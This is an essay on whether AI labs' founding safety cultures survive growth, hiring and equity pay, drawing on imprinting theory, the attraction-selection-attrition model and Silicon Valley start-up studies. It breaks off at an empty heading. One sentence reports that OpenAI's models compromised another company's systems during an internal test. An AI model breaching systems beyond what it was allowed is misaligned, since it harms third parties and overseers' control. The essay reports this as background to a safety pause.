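# Founders, Hiring and Exit: Whether a Safety Culture Can Outlast Growth and Equity Pay

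## Structure, culture and the two routes between them

An organization's culture is the set of beliefs, values and habits that its members share and pass on to newcomers. Researchers disagree about where such cultures come from. One explanation, imprinting theory, is that conditions at a firm's founding continue to shape it after those conditions have passed. Another, the attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model, is that a firm is shaped by who applies, who gets hired and who leaves.

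Both theories bear on whether a safety culture can last at artificial intelligence companies. People who feared the technology founded some of the companies that now build the most powerful AI systems, and they recruited others who shared the fear. These companies have since grown very large, and they pay their staff partly in shares. The founders' caution may not survive the growth or the pay in shares.

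A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples.

### Four terms

Structure means a firm's formal arrangements for ownership, governance, reporting lines, rules and pay, which would stay in force even if the firm replaced every employee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes an unusually elaborate structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share with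 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees get stock that carries votes only on limited matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust takes over once enough founders leave.

Incentives are the rewards and penalties that structure attaches to what people do. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a total of $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million per employee, though a few very large holdings probably pull the average well above what a typical employee has. Both product delays and accidents can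 lower the value of those holdings, so equity gives employees a reason to avoid each.

Equity compensation is pay in shares, in options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now) or in restricted stock units (a promise of shares later). Employees earn this equity on a vesting schedule, often over about four years, and forfeit the unvested part if they quit early. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the company sometimes arranges a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. A public listing puts the shares on a stock exchange, where anyone can trade them. A lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling for some time after the listing.

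Anthropic's listing shows how these are connected. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the lock-up allowed directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, except founders, to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, and it releases more in stages over the following year. The shares opened at $111.50 on a Wednesday and closed at $88.30 that Friday, so an employee with 100,000 shares lost $2.3 million on paper.

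Organizational culture is harder to define than structure. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, the psychologist Edgar Schein defined it as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. The teaching matters most here, because beliefs that disappear with the people who first held them hardly amount to a culture.

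OpenAI is one example. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". He objected to its habit of trial and error, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", along with OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. Readers who reject Robinson's verdict can still accept his description, since OpenAI has its own name for the habit, "iterative deployment".

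Safety culture is the part of a culture that governs how members weigh, report and act on the risk of serious harm. By this definition every firm has one, good or bad. The nuclear industry, where the term developed, defines it more strictly. The definition in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* requires a collective commitment to put safety above competing goals. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2018) pointed out in *The use and abuse of culture* that most businesses have no safety culture at all under the similar international definition, which makes safety an "overriding priority". The first, neutral definition is more useful for comparing companies.

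In AI, for example, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some employees of the two companies fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Their fear is evidence about how staff weigh risk, but weaker evidence about how the companies handle it. Employees may talk to a reporter because their colleagues take danger seriously, or because nobody inside the company would listen.

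### The claim that culture follows structure

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) on its latest deployment models for two weeks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, it also kept its largest planned run on hold. The month before, its models had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and further tests suggested that a coming model might have "critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI accepted a delay for the sake of safety, but outsiders can't tell from the pause alone whether it did so because a written rule required it, because regulators and customers were watching, or because its leaders were inclined to stop in such cases.

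One school of safety research holds that culture follows structure, so investigators should look first at rules and rewards. If that is right, they should trace a safety failure to incentives and organizational design, and distrust any report that ends with a call for better values.

Hopkins's main example is a railway where trains had to arrive within three minutes of schedule. Supervisors interrogated late drivers, and in extreme cases the company fined them or suspended them for the day. Staff compiled punctuality figures for top management twice a day. Drivers came to care intensely about punctuality, and the inquiry into the Glenbrook train crash in New South Wales named that culture as one of the causes, because the driver was speeding to make up time. Hopkins contrasts this with BP's refinery at Texas City. A few months before a major accident there, BP had trained its workers to notice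 faint warning signs. The workers learned to spot and report them, but soon gave up because BP had set aside no resources to respond.

Ted Baker, a former chief inspector of English hospitals, makes the same case for medicine. In *Culture Follows Structure* (2026) he argues that thirty years of patient-safety inquiries have called for cultural change, yet the same failures recur. He says staff who stay silent are adapting rationally to a system that does nothing with what they report. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI developers. Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to see a breach of safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett and colleagues trace it to organizational structure "and the culture that structure sustains", and argue that it can happen without anyone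 intending harm. They recommend safety teams that the managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule.

Hopkins and Baker argue mostly from cases and long experience. Barkett and colleagues study three disasters (the space shuttle *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX), and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Their comparison includes no firms that had similar structures but avoided disaster.

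There is also a problem of definition, which seems more serious. Hopkins defines culture as collective practice, the way people do things in a given group, so his railway's monitoring and sanctions count both as part of the culture and as the structure that created it. Baker's list of the "structural features" of good hospitals includes a belief, held by staff, that raising a concern would make a difference. Conversely, the contents page of the 1991 report on safety culture from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, puts management structures, resources, rewards and sanctions under the heading of safety culture. If either term includes the other, "culture follows structure" becomes true by definition. It is a substantive claim only if culture means something that could, at least in principle, differ between two firms with the same rules.

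Some writers on AI think culture does differ from structure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes culture as a "permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one and matters most when incentives point the wrong way. But the paper concedes that whether such an act changes anything depends on the authority and incentives around it. Robinson wants the debate about AI companies to go beyond particular rules or new laws to their culture in general, according to a Ukrainian report on his resignation (Syzov, 2026). Yet he proposes that they run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and laborious planning, much of which is structure.

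Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. A low score does not prove that a company's risk culture is weak, because the scores cover only published policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore urges auditors to check whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses, not merely whether it has a policy.

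### Two routes from structure to culture

If structure does produce culture, imprinting is one possible mechanism. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe set out the idea in 1965, and Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik later tied it to sensitive periods, the short spells when an organization is unusually open to outside influence. According to Bryant's (2014) summary of the research, the features that persist typically include a venture's first structure, culture, identity, networks and routines. Structure can therefore be an imprint itself, or it can leave a cultural imprint that outlasts it. For example, a founder might read every incident report for the first two years and then stop, but employees might still write careful reports out of habit a decade later.

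The ASA model offers a different route. Benjamin Schneider, who proposed it, held that "the attributes of people" are the fundamental determinants of how organizations behave (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). People apply to organizations whose staff resemble them, those organizations hire people like their existing staff, and people who don't fit leave. Schneider put people first, but his model is compatible with the structural view because pay, hiring rules and vesting schedules all affect who applies and who stays. A lab that offers enormous equity will attract different people from one that offers a modest salary, and its culture can shift even if no employee's values change.

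### Why a firm may still behave as it did at the start

Suppose a lab delayed its launches for extra testing in its first year and still does so in its tenth. There are three different explanations for this, so the delays alone don't show that the founders' culture has lasted.

- The same rules are still in force. A policy requires the extra tests, and people comply.
- The same kind of people are still there. The lab keeps attracting and keeping staff who would insist on the tests anyway.
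- Newcomers have learned the old beliefs. They arrived with no strong views and picked up from colleagues that this is how a careful lab works. The usual word for this is socialization.

The explanations differ in what would end the delays. If only the rule sustains them, they stop soon after someone repeals it. If they depend on the kind of person the lab employs, they survive repeal but fade as different people replace the staff. If they come from learned beliefs, they could survive both repeal and turnover, provided that enough experienced staff remain to teach newcomers and the lab does not hire faster than those staff can teach.

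Real companies usually combine the three. Anthropic's founders are still at the company, and their votes secure their control, so continuity there is little evidence of whether their beliefs would outlast them. OpenAI is closer to a test of turnover. Robinson described himself as one of its longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, so people staying on cannot explain much of whatever has lasted there since its founding in 2015. The clearest cases are firms whose founders leave early. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips followed a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after starting it, so their continued presence cannot explain anything that stayed the same.

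### Two labs

To sharpen the disagreement, imagine two AI labs with the same charter, pay and regulators. The founders of one, the worried lab, were afraid of the technology, while the founders of the other, the unworried lab, thought the dangers were overblown. Ten years later, most of the staff at both labs have never worked with the founders. How should we expect the labs to differ?

On a strict structural view, the two workforces should now differ little, because both have faced the same rewards and penalties for a decade and any early difference should have worn away. Hopkins would expect that to happen quickly. He dismisses the common estimate that a big organization needs five to seven years to change its culture, and he cites a Korean shipyard where Shell's contract required the dismissal of the senior manager if a worker died. He reports that safety behavior changed at once after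 the first dismissal.

Imprinting theory predicts a lasting difference between the two labs, especially in matters that no rule covers. Suppose that three days before a launch, an engineer gets an odd test result that neither lab's procedures cover. At the worried lab she would raise it because people there always have, while at the unworried lab she might make a note and carry on.

The ASA model also predicts that the labs will differ, but only for as long as they attract, hire and keep different kinds of people. Identical pay makes that less likely. If both labs become famous and rich, they may recruit the same graduates, which would weaken the sorting that kept them apart.

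A defender of the structural view could fairly reply that real founders not only hold beliefs but also decide who reports to whom, which tests are compulsory and whom to promote. Hopkins himself says that structures reflect the priorities of top leaders. If the labs differed after ten years, their structures might never have quite matched, perhaps because someone at the worried lab had long ago written a rule about odd test results. The experiment therefore has to hold the internal rules fixed as well as the charters. Any difference that then lasts ten years must come from who works at each lab or from what they have learned from one another.

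## Organizational imprinting: what it claims and how an imprint persists

Imprinting theory comes from a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. He wanted to explain why whole industries differ, and said little about what founders believe. A later reprint, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), opens with the point that people can invent only the kinds of organization that their society has the means to run. They tend to start such organizations once the means appear, and the basic form then stays much the same.

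His example was urban construction, with its specialized craft workers, a subcontractor for each craft, craft unions, and a contract between the construction firm and the customer. Europeans worked out this arrangement before the industrial revolution, and cities still organize construction this way. It required dense settlement, guild-like bodies to train craftsmen outside the family, courts that would enforce a contract, and laborers who were free to change employers. Cities had these conditions, while farming societies usually had none of them.

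If Stinchcombe was right, how firms work today should be related to the age of their industry. In 1988, Baron, Jennings and Dobbin tested a version of this on American industries between 1935 and 1946, and found that how employers controlled their workers did vary with the period in which the industry began.

Stinchcombe offered three reasons why an old form might last. It may still be the best one for the job. Tradition, ideology and the interests of people who benefit from it may protect it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it can survive with an outdated form. The first reason doesn't fit the theory well, because a practice that survives on its merits doesn't need a historical explanation, and Stinchcombe thought merit partly explained why old forms lasted in construction. Features that have outlived their usefulness are better examples of imprinting. Marquis, in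 *Theorizing Historical Processes*, cites research on Lithuanian firms that started under socialism and had trouble adapting after market reforms.

Founders came into the theory later. In 1975, John Kimberly applied it to single organizations rather than industries. He compared American organizations for disabled people that opened before or during the Second World War with those that opened after it, and found that the two groups differed in whether they mainly ran production or mainly offered rehabilitation. Later researchers also treated the founder as a source of imprints, and Bryant cites work in which founders' values and beliefs become fixed in a venture's culture and norms of behavior. The hope that founders who worry about safety can leave behind a company with the same concern depends on this later version of the theory, and Stinchcombe's own evidence does little to support it.

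### A definition, tried on American banks

Marquis and Tilcsik's 2013 review defines imprinting as a process in which an organization, during "a brief period of susceptibility", develops characteristics that reflect prominent features of its environment. These characteristics then persist even though the environment changes a great deal. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) quote the full definition in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*.

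American banks are a good test of imprinting because states once set their own rules on whether a bank could open branches, and deregulation from 1978 gave banks new freedom to buy other banks. Marquis and Zhi Huang found in 2010 that banks' part in the acquisitions that followed varied with the branching rules in force when each bank was founded. In Marquis's view, conditions at a bank's founding affected how well it could manage scattered branches, and therefore how inclined it was to buy banks in other states.

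The banks clearly meet the third part of the definition, because the difference remained after the law changed. They also meet the second, because a branching law is a very prominent feature of a bank's environment. The first part, that founding was a sensitive period, is harder to check. A researcher would have to show that the law in a bank's first years mattered more than the law in, say, its twentieth year. An association with founding conditions isn't enough to establish this by itself.

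The second part is harder to apply to founders. If a founder dislikes Friday meetings and the company still avoids them thirty years later, it is unclear whether the habit is an imprint of the environment. It would qualify under the broad view in *What's Past Is Prologue* (Simsek, Fox and Heavey, 2015), a review of 119 imprinting studies. According to Favero and colleagues, the review includes individuals, groups and existing organizations as sources of imprints alongside the wider environment, and it includes culture, structures, resources and ways of thinking among the things that can be imprinted. This breadth is convenient for studying founders, but it means the second part excludes very little.

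Founding is one sensitive period, and Marquis lists going public and changing the main business as others. The theory therefore implies that new influences during a stock market listing could leave a mark as deep as the founders'. The older mark can still persist. Marquis and Tilcsik, quoted in *Managing history* by Sinha and colleagues, compare imprints to layers of sediment. New layers settle on top without sweeping the old ones away, and layers from sensitive periods erode especially slowly.

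### What keeps an imprint in place

Suppose the founder of an AI lab insists that a second team repeat the tests for dangerous abilities before every launch, and then the founder leaves. Why would the lab still repeat the tests ten years later?

One reason is inertia. Other routines have formed around the second test, such as the launch calendar, the staffing plan and the software that tracks results, so dropping it means changing them too. Researchers who study the births and deaths of organizations argue that standardized routines make old and large organizations especially hard to change. Kelly and Amburgey found some support for this among American airlines between 1962 and 1985. Older airlines were less likely to change their core features, and airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again. A lab that rewrites its launch process every few months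 gets practice at rewriting it, so inertia may protect the second test much less there than at an old airline.

The second team will also defend its own existence, because it has a manager, a budget and people whose careers depend on it. Warren Boeker's work on American semiconductor firms, published in the late 1980s, shows how a founding choice can create such interests. As Favero and colleagues summarize it, a firm's first strategy gave influence to particular departments, such as research and development in a firm that aimed to be first to market, or operations in one that aimed to produce cheaply. That influence then helped keep the strategy in place. So a founder who wants caution to last would do well to give cautious people power early, although other departments, such as sales, will also acquire interests to defend.

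After enough time, staff stop asking why the second test exists. New engineers learn it as part of the job, and skipping it would seem odd. Marquis calls this internalization or institutionalization, and treats it as the main thing that sustains an imprint. Research by Yuliya Snihur and Christoph Zott on six organizations suggests how an imprint can outlive a founder. According to IESE Insight, a business school's research digest, they found that a founder's taste for new business models passes to staff through mentoring and role modelling, when staff see the founder as someone to emulate. A taste for caution might pass on the same way, but it is less obviously attractive to imitate, because a prevented accident is harder to see than a successful business model.

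Stinchcombe's point about competition matters more for AI companies than for most, because frontier developers compete hard and so lack one of the conditions under which he expected old forms to survive. If the second test adds two weeks to each launch, a lab with no close rivals can keep it indefinitely, but one that loses customers during those weeks has a reason to drop it every time.

Competition doesn't always wipe out an imprint, though. Damon Phillips and Young-Kyu Kim studied companies that recorded jazz in the American Midwest between 1920 and 1929, comparing firms founded before 1917, when jazz became a commercial business, with firms founded later. The older companies tended to protect their high-status identity even when this cost them sales. When they did record jazz, they released it under pseudonyms. Their old identity had survived and still shaped their behavior, but partly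 by leading them to hide what they were doing. An AI company could likewise sincerely see itself as the careful one while doing most of what its rivals do.

The last mechanism is succession. Founders may pick or attract successors like themselves. Christine Beckman and Diane Burton, using firms from the Stanford study of Silicon Valley start-ups, found that experienced founders tended to attract experienced managers, and that later top teams resembled the founding team. They measured resemblance in careers and job functions. Shared beliefs matter more for safety, and successors with similar backgrounds may not hold them, since a founder who is a physicist may well hire another physicist who thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

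Favero and colleagues argue that none of this is automatic. They describe persistence as the outcome of a contest, in which founders spread their own view of the business and resist change while other people in the firm push rival views. Each side reinterprets the company's past to suit its case. That seems right, and it makes the second test look harder to pass than a list of mechanisms would suggest, because someone has to keep winning the argument for the imprint.

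### Path dependence, general inertia and the founder who stays

Path dependence is the concept closest to imprinting. A process is path-dependent when an early event, perhaps a chance one, leads to further steps that each make the chosen path harder to leave. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. As more people learned the layout, more manufacturers built it, which led still more people to learn it. The outcome of a path-dependent process depends mostly on these later steps and little on the starting conditions, whereas an imprint comes mostly from the starting conditions. Marquis adds that a path-dependent effect grows over time as the process feeds on itself, while an imprint holds steady or fades.

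The line between imprinting and path dependence is not always clear. The keyboard's designers seem to have chosen the layout to stop the type arms from colliding, and Matsushita's VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax with the help of a deal with Hollywood studios. Marquis concludes that an imprint can set off a path-dependent process that reinforces it. At the imaginary lab, the founder's rule would be the imprint. If careful testing then won the lab cautious customers, whose money paid for more testing, path dependence would have taken over. *History matters for organizations* offers a typology that helps keep the two apart by treating the short juncture when a feature forms separately from the longer period afterwards, when the past's influence may strengthen, hold or weaken. The typology allows for inertial decay and dissipation as well as imprinting.

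General inertia is easier to distinguish from imprinting, at least in principle. An inert organization resists every change, whether the practice is old or new. If the lab's staff would defend a rule from its eighth year as strongly as one from its first, inertia explains their resistance and the founding has no special role.

For AI companies, the most important distinction is between a culture that persists as an imprint and one that a founder still maintains. A founder in charge can renew a culture every week by promoting some people, overruling others and asking about safety in meetings. A culture that lasts only while the founder stays has not been shown to be an imprint.

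Much of the classic evidence is open to this doubt. Boeker studied which business functions (such as engineering or marketing) mattered most in semiconductor firms at the start and whether they still did later. The founder's professional background and the period in which the firm began both affected the initial ranking. But the ranking was more likely to last if the founder had stayed longer, if the firm was younger, or if it was performing well. Whether a firm kept its first strategy depended partly on how much of the company its founding managers still owned. Similarly, Teresa Nelson's 2003 study of companies after they went public found that founders had more influence where they remained chief executive.

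Imprinting could still explain Boeker's pattern. Long tenure might give a founder time to teach more people, and the effects would then last after the founder left. But the pattern fits equally well if the founder was still there enforcing the original priorities. The same doubt applies to Anthropic, whose founders have not left. Commitments that founders write into a charter can also outlast them, because the charter is legally binding even if nobody shares the beliefs behind it.

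### An opera house and a social venture

The founders of the Paris Opera were long gone by the French Revolution, so their presence cannot explain how its imprint persisted. On July 14, 1789, a crowd on its way to the Bastille broke into the Opera and took whatever weapons it could find. The Opera's royal connections, special privileges and lavish productions tied it to the world the Revolution was attacking, yet Revolutionary officials spared and even protected it. In *Backstage at the Revolution*, Victoria Johnson draws on royal edicts, private letters and Revolutionary records to trace this survival to the Opera's identity as a uniquely privileged emblem of French culture, which the conditions of its founding had established about a century earlier.

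Johnson also changed how researchers think about founding. She argues that founders choose elements from their surroundings and combine them creatively, while powerful outsiders help or obstruct them, whereas Stinchcombe's followers had tended to treat founders as simply passing on the influence of their environment. The Opera, for example, was an opera company organized as a royal academy. The equivalent in a modern lab would be founders who borrow one part of their design from a university and another from a software start-up, with investors pressing for more of the start-up.

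Times Higher Education's review, *Backstage at the Revolution*, suggests that French cultural glory was passing from the king to the nation, as it did with the Louvre, and that this may help explain why courtly display survived into a supposedly austere republic. If so, the new rulers wanted an opulent opera for reasons of their own, and its founding mattered less. The Opera's royal privilege also kept rival companies off its ground, so it had long enjoyed the shelter from competition that Stinchcombe listed among his reasons for persistence. According to Ravel, in *Review of Backstage at the Revolution*, the company eventually got back most of the privileges it had held before 1789. The Opera shows that something from a founding can last through a political upheaval and more than a century of staff turnover, but because those privileges were part of its structure, it can't show that culture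 was the cause.

De Cuyper and colleagues studied a smaller and more useful case, a social venture whose founders left early. They observed it closely through ethnography, whereas Johnson had to rely on archives. They found that members passed on the original imprint from below, a process they call imprint reinforcement. New leadership and the outside world also influenced the venture, and after the founding period it took on a second imprint through processes the researchers call imprint reforming and imprint coupling. The result was a "sedimented" imprint that combined the old and the new.

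Their most interesting finding is that the first imprint persisted while its function and outward form changed. Something similar happened at the banks, where an ability that came from local branching turned out to be useful for buying distant banks. Marquis and Huang called this exaptation, a biological term for a trait that developed for one purpose coming to serve another. Sinha and colleagues cite several studies in which managers make such changes deliberately, by favoring one imprint over others or by adapting it to a new use.

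The same could happen to a safety practice. Imagine that a lab's founders created the second test to decide whether a model should be launched at all. Years later the team still runs it diligently, but nobody has stopped a launch in a long time, and the results go mainly into a document that reassures customers. A visitor would see the founders' practice still in use. Judging whether the safety culture has lasted therefore requires finding out what the practice now decides, which is much harder to observe from outside than whether it exists.

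### Reading backwards from survivors

The main objection to imprinting research is that it often starts from the present. A researcher finds an organization with a striking old feature, looks back at its founding, finds something similar there and links the two. In a 2014 passage quoted by Favero and colleagues, Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken complained that such studies only look back at "a kind of stylized past" and show little interest in what happened between then and now. They also criticized Johnson for applying modern ideas such as stakeholder power to the 17th century.

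Looking back also means looking only at organizations that still exist. Stinchcombe stressed the "liability of newness", and Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a podcast's guide to his 1965 essay, notes that many new forms of organization fail as a result. Leaving out the failures can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose the founders of a hundred labs all require the second test, and half the labs drop it within ten years. Suppose too that the test prevents ruinous accidents, so that 40 of the 50 labs that kept it survive, but only 10 of the 50 that dropped it. Someone who visits the survivors will find the test at 40 of 50 labs and may conclude that founders' rules last 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. If careful labs instead lost out to faster ones and closed, looking only at survivors would make founders' rules seem more fragile than they were.

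In their review, Simsek, Fox and Heavey judged that the theory and evidence on imprinting had left its nature, sources and mechanisms blurred. They wrote that studies in the field often compare outcomes across organizations and leave the process itself "black boxed". A typical study records conditions at founding and some outcome years later, and shows that the two are associated. It does not record what people did in the meantime, or whether they kept the old feature out of habit, self-interest or conviction.

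The objection seems stronger against claims about how imprints last than against the claim that they exist. Survivorship is a serious problem for a single famous case like the Opera, but less so for the bank study, which compared banks with different origins after a common change in the law. If founding conditions left no trace, we would not expect the surviving banks to differ by those conditions, although the different rules may also have affected which banks survived. The complaint about the missing process is harder to answer. The studies that come nearest to showing an imprint passing from one person to the next are Snihur and Zott's, which covered six organizations, and De Cuyper and colleagues', which covered one, and neither was about safety.

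The gap matters in practice because the mechanisms fail in different ways. According to research that Favero and colleagues review, a change of management or a period of poor results can wear an imprint away, while repeated commitment or learning can deepen it. A lab whose caution depends on a powerful safety team could lose that caution in one reorganization.

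## Evidence from Silicon Valley start-ups on founders' employment blueprints

In 1994 James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford's business school began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms. They asked the founders what kind of organization they had meant to build, which most imprinting research has to infer. They also asked the current chief executives the same question about the present, and followed the firms until June 2001. They did not ask about safety, and the firms made software, chips and medical devices. But the study shows how often a founder's ideas about employing people survive for several years, and what happens to firms that drop them.

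### How the researchers measured a blueprint

An employment blueprint is a founder's or chief executive's idea of how to select employees, attach them to the firm and control their work. For *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) used commercial directories to list 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had about ten or more employees. They wrote to 250, and 109 agreed to take part. In later rounds, they added firms from an updated directory and very young firms they had found in the local business press. The final sample had 177 independent companies, 156 of which gave usable answers about their blueprints. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

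Each chief executive named the founder who could best describe the company's origins. *The Company They Keep* (Burton, 2001) reports that the interviews with founders usually lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked whether the founder had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". The researchers then read the transcripts without fixed categories and found that the answers differed along three dimensions.

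- Attachment is the reason people would stay. Some founders hoped for a family-like bond with the company, which the researchers called love. Others relied on interesting work, or simply on money.
- Selection is what the founder looked for in a recruit, which could be the skills for an immediate task, long-term potential, or fit with the values and people already there.
- Control is how the founder expected to keep work on track. The options were peers and a shared culture, professional standards that people brought with them, formal procedures, or the boss watching in person.

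These options allow 36 combinations, but five of them account for 88 of the 154 founders in Burton's count.

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Familiar model | Founders (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | University science | 13 |
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | Project team | 50 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | Family | 11 |
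| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | Modern large organization | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | Early factory | 6 |

Most of the other founders differed from at least one of the five blueprints in only one respect. For example, a founder who wanted love, fit and direct oversight matched the commitment blueprint except on control, a combination the researchers compared to an autocratic cult.

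The categories are less solid than they look in the table. The researchers built them from the same interviews they later analyzed, and an earlier paper on 100 of the firms, *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), had four types, including one called "factory". The engineering blueprint was also the default. If a founder did not clearly rank one option above the others, the coders recorded work, skills and peer control, so some of the 50 engineering founders may just have been vague. The coders recorded what people had in mind, not what their companies did, so a blueprint "persists" in this study when the chief executive's stated idea matches the founder's.

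Founders drew their blueprints partly from their surroundings. Burton found the star blueprint at 9 of 22 medical firms but only 2 of 72 computer firms. The difference probably arose because medical start-ups recruit from universities and copy how universities work. This fits Stinchcombe's original theory, that surroundings shape an organization, better than it fits the idea that founders impose their private convictions on a company.

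### How many blueprints lasted

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared founders' answers with chief executives'. In 94 of 156 firms (60%), both answers fell into the same category. Chance alone would have produced about 46 matches, so founders' blueprints do carry over to some extent.

The 60% figure is a little high because 48 of the 94 matches are firms in a leftover category, which covers every combination outside the five named blueprints. A firm could switch from one unusual combination to another and still count as a match. Among the 86 firms that began with a named blueprint, 46 kept it, or 53%. The share was somewhat higher for firms that began with the commitment blueprint, where 7 of 11 kept it and none of the other four became a bureaucracy. Of the 49 firms that began with the engineering blueprint, 25 kept it and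 12 became bureaucracies.

A blueprint's persistence depends heavily on whether the founder is still in charge. Baron and colleagues report that, among firms with usable data on staff turnover, 57% of those still led by a founder had changed none of the three dimensions. Where someone else was chief executive, only 23% had changed none, and 40% had changed at least two. Similarly, in the larger 2006 sample, about two-thirds of the firms that had never brought in an outside chief executive kept the founder's blueprint, compared with 18 of the 60 that had brought one in.

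This gap greatly weakens the imprinting claim. As with Boeker's semiconductor firms, a founder who is still there may be maintaining the blueprint. At many founder-led firms the same person may have answered both questions, in which case a match mostly shows that the founder has not changed his or her mind. The real test is the firms with a new chief executive, where the blueprints matched in 23% of cases, or about a dozen firms. By Burton's counts, two founders picked at random from the sample would have agreed on all three dimensions about 14% of the time, largely because so many gave the engineering answer. A successor's blueprint therefore matched the founder's only somewhat more often than a randomly chosen founder's would have.

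A blueprint can change even if the founder stays, since 43% of founder-led firms had changed some part of theirs. The data also cover small companies over short periods. The median firm in the turnover data had about 40 employees, and the largest had fewer than 1,700, which is much smaller than Anthropic is now. Since blueprints often fail to survive six years in companies where everyone can know the founder, they would probably not survive better in a company where most people can't.

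### When the founder dies instead

Companies rarely change chief executives at random, which could explain the gap. Investors who want more formal management may remove the founder to get it, in which case the wish for change causes the departure rather than the reverse. To isolate the effect of a founder's absence, researchers need to study founders who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans.

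In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, Kim and Kim (2024) compared start-ups that suddenly lost a founder to premature death with similar start-ups whose founders remained. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the study covers 33,000 American start-ups in census data from 1990 to 2015 and counts a company as changed if it switched industry or location.

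Companies became less likely to change after a founder died, especially if the death came during a recession. Rice Business puts the drop at about 24%, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* puts it at about 50%, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The effect was weaker when the founder had long experience in the same industry, which suggests that such founders had already been keeping the company from changing.

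This probably doesn't contradict the Stanford results, in which companies without their founders changed more, because the two studies cover different kinds of departure. A board that replaces a founder often wants a new direction, whereas a founder's death removes the person who could have organized one and puts nobody in particular in their place. So the 23% figure may partly reflect what boards want, and a founder's ideas might last longer in a company that nobody was trying to change.

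That gives imprinting theory only weak support, because moving to another city or industry is very different from changing a culture, and a company can stay where it is while its habits deteriorate. Kim and Kim's preferred explanation is also that founders are unusually good at gathering the resources a big change requires. If a firm stays put because nobody can coordinate a move, that doesn't show it is being faithful to its founder's values.

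### Founders' ideas and the number of managers

Better evidence for imprinting comes from an outcome the researchers could measure without asking anyone about the past. In *Building the iron cage*, Baron et al. (1999) studied how management and administration grow in young firms. They measured administrative intensity, roughly the amount of managerial and administrative overhead a firm carries at a given size. The founder's original blueprint predicted administrative intensity at the time of the researchers' visit, but the current chief executive's blueprint did not.

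Every founder's blueprint in the study is a memory, on average about six years old, and a founder who now runs a company full of managers may wrongly remember always having wanted procedures. But if people were fitting their answers to the company around them, the chief executives' answers should have fitted best, since they described the present. Yet only the founders' answers were related to present overhead. Some founders also admitted that their first ideas had been naive, which people don't usually do when they are revising the past to make it look better.

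The argument is good, but it assumes that founders and chief executives are biased in the same way. A chief executive hired to reform a company might describe the firm they want, while the founder, looking back, describes the one that exists. Timing could also explain part of the result. If a successor arrived last year, most of the company's managers are there because of earlier decisions, and the successor's ideas may show up later.

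Even so, the result suggests an effect that can last after a firm's leaders change their minds. *The Road Taken* found something similar for personnel policy, where the founder's blueprint helped predict which policies and documents a firm adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it hired a full-time human resources manager. In both cases the founder's ideas ended up in job titles and paperwork, so the strongest sign of an imprint in the Stanford data is that founders' beliefs about people turn into formal arrangements. It is much harder to tell from the data whether the beliefs themselves also lasted.

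### What a change of blueprint costs

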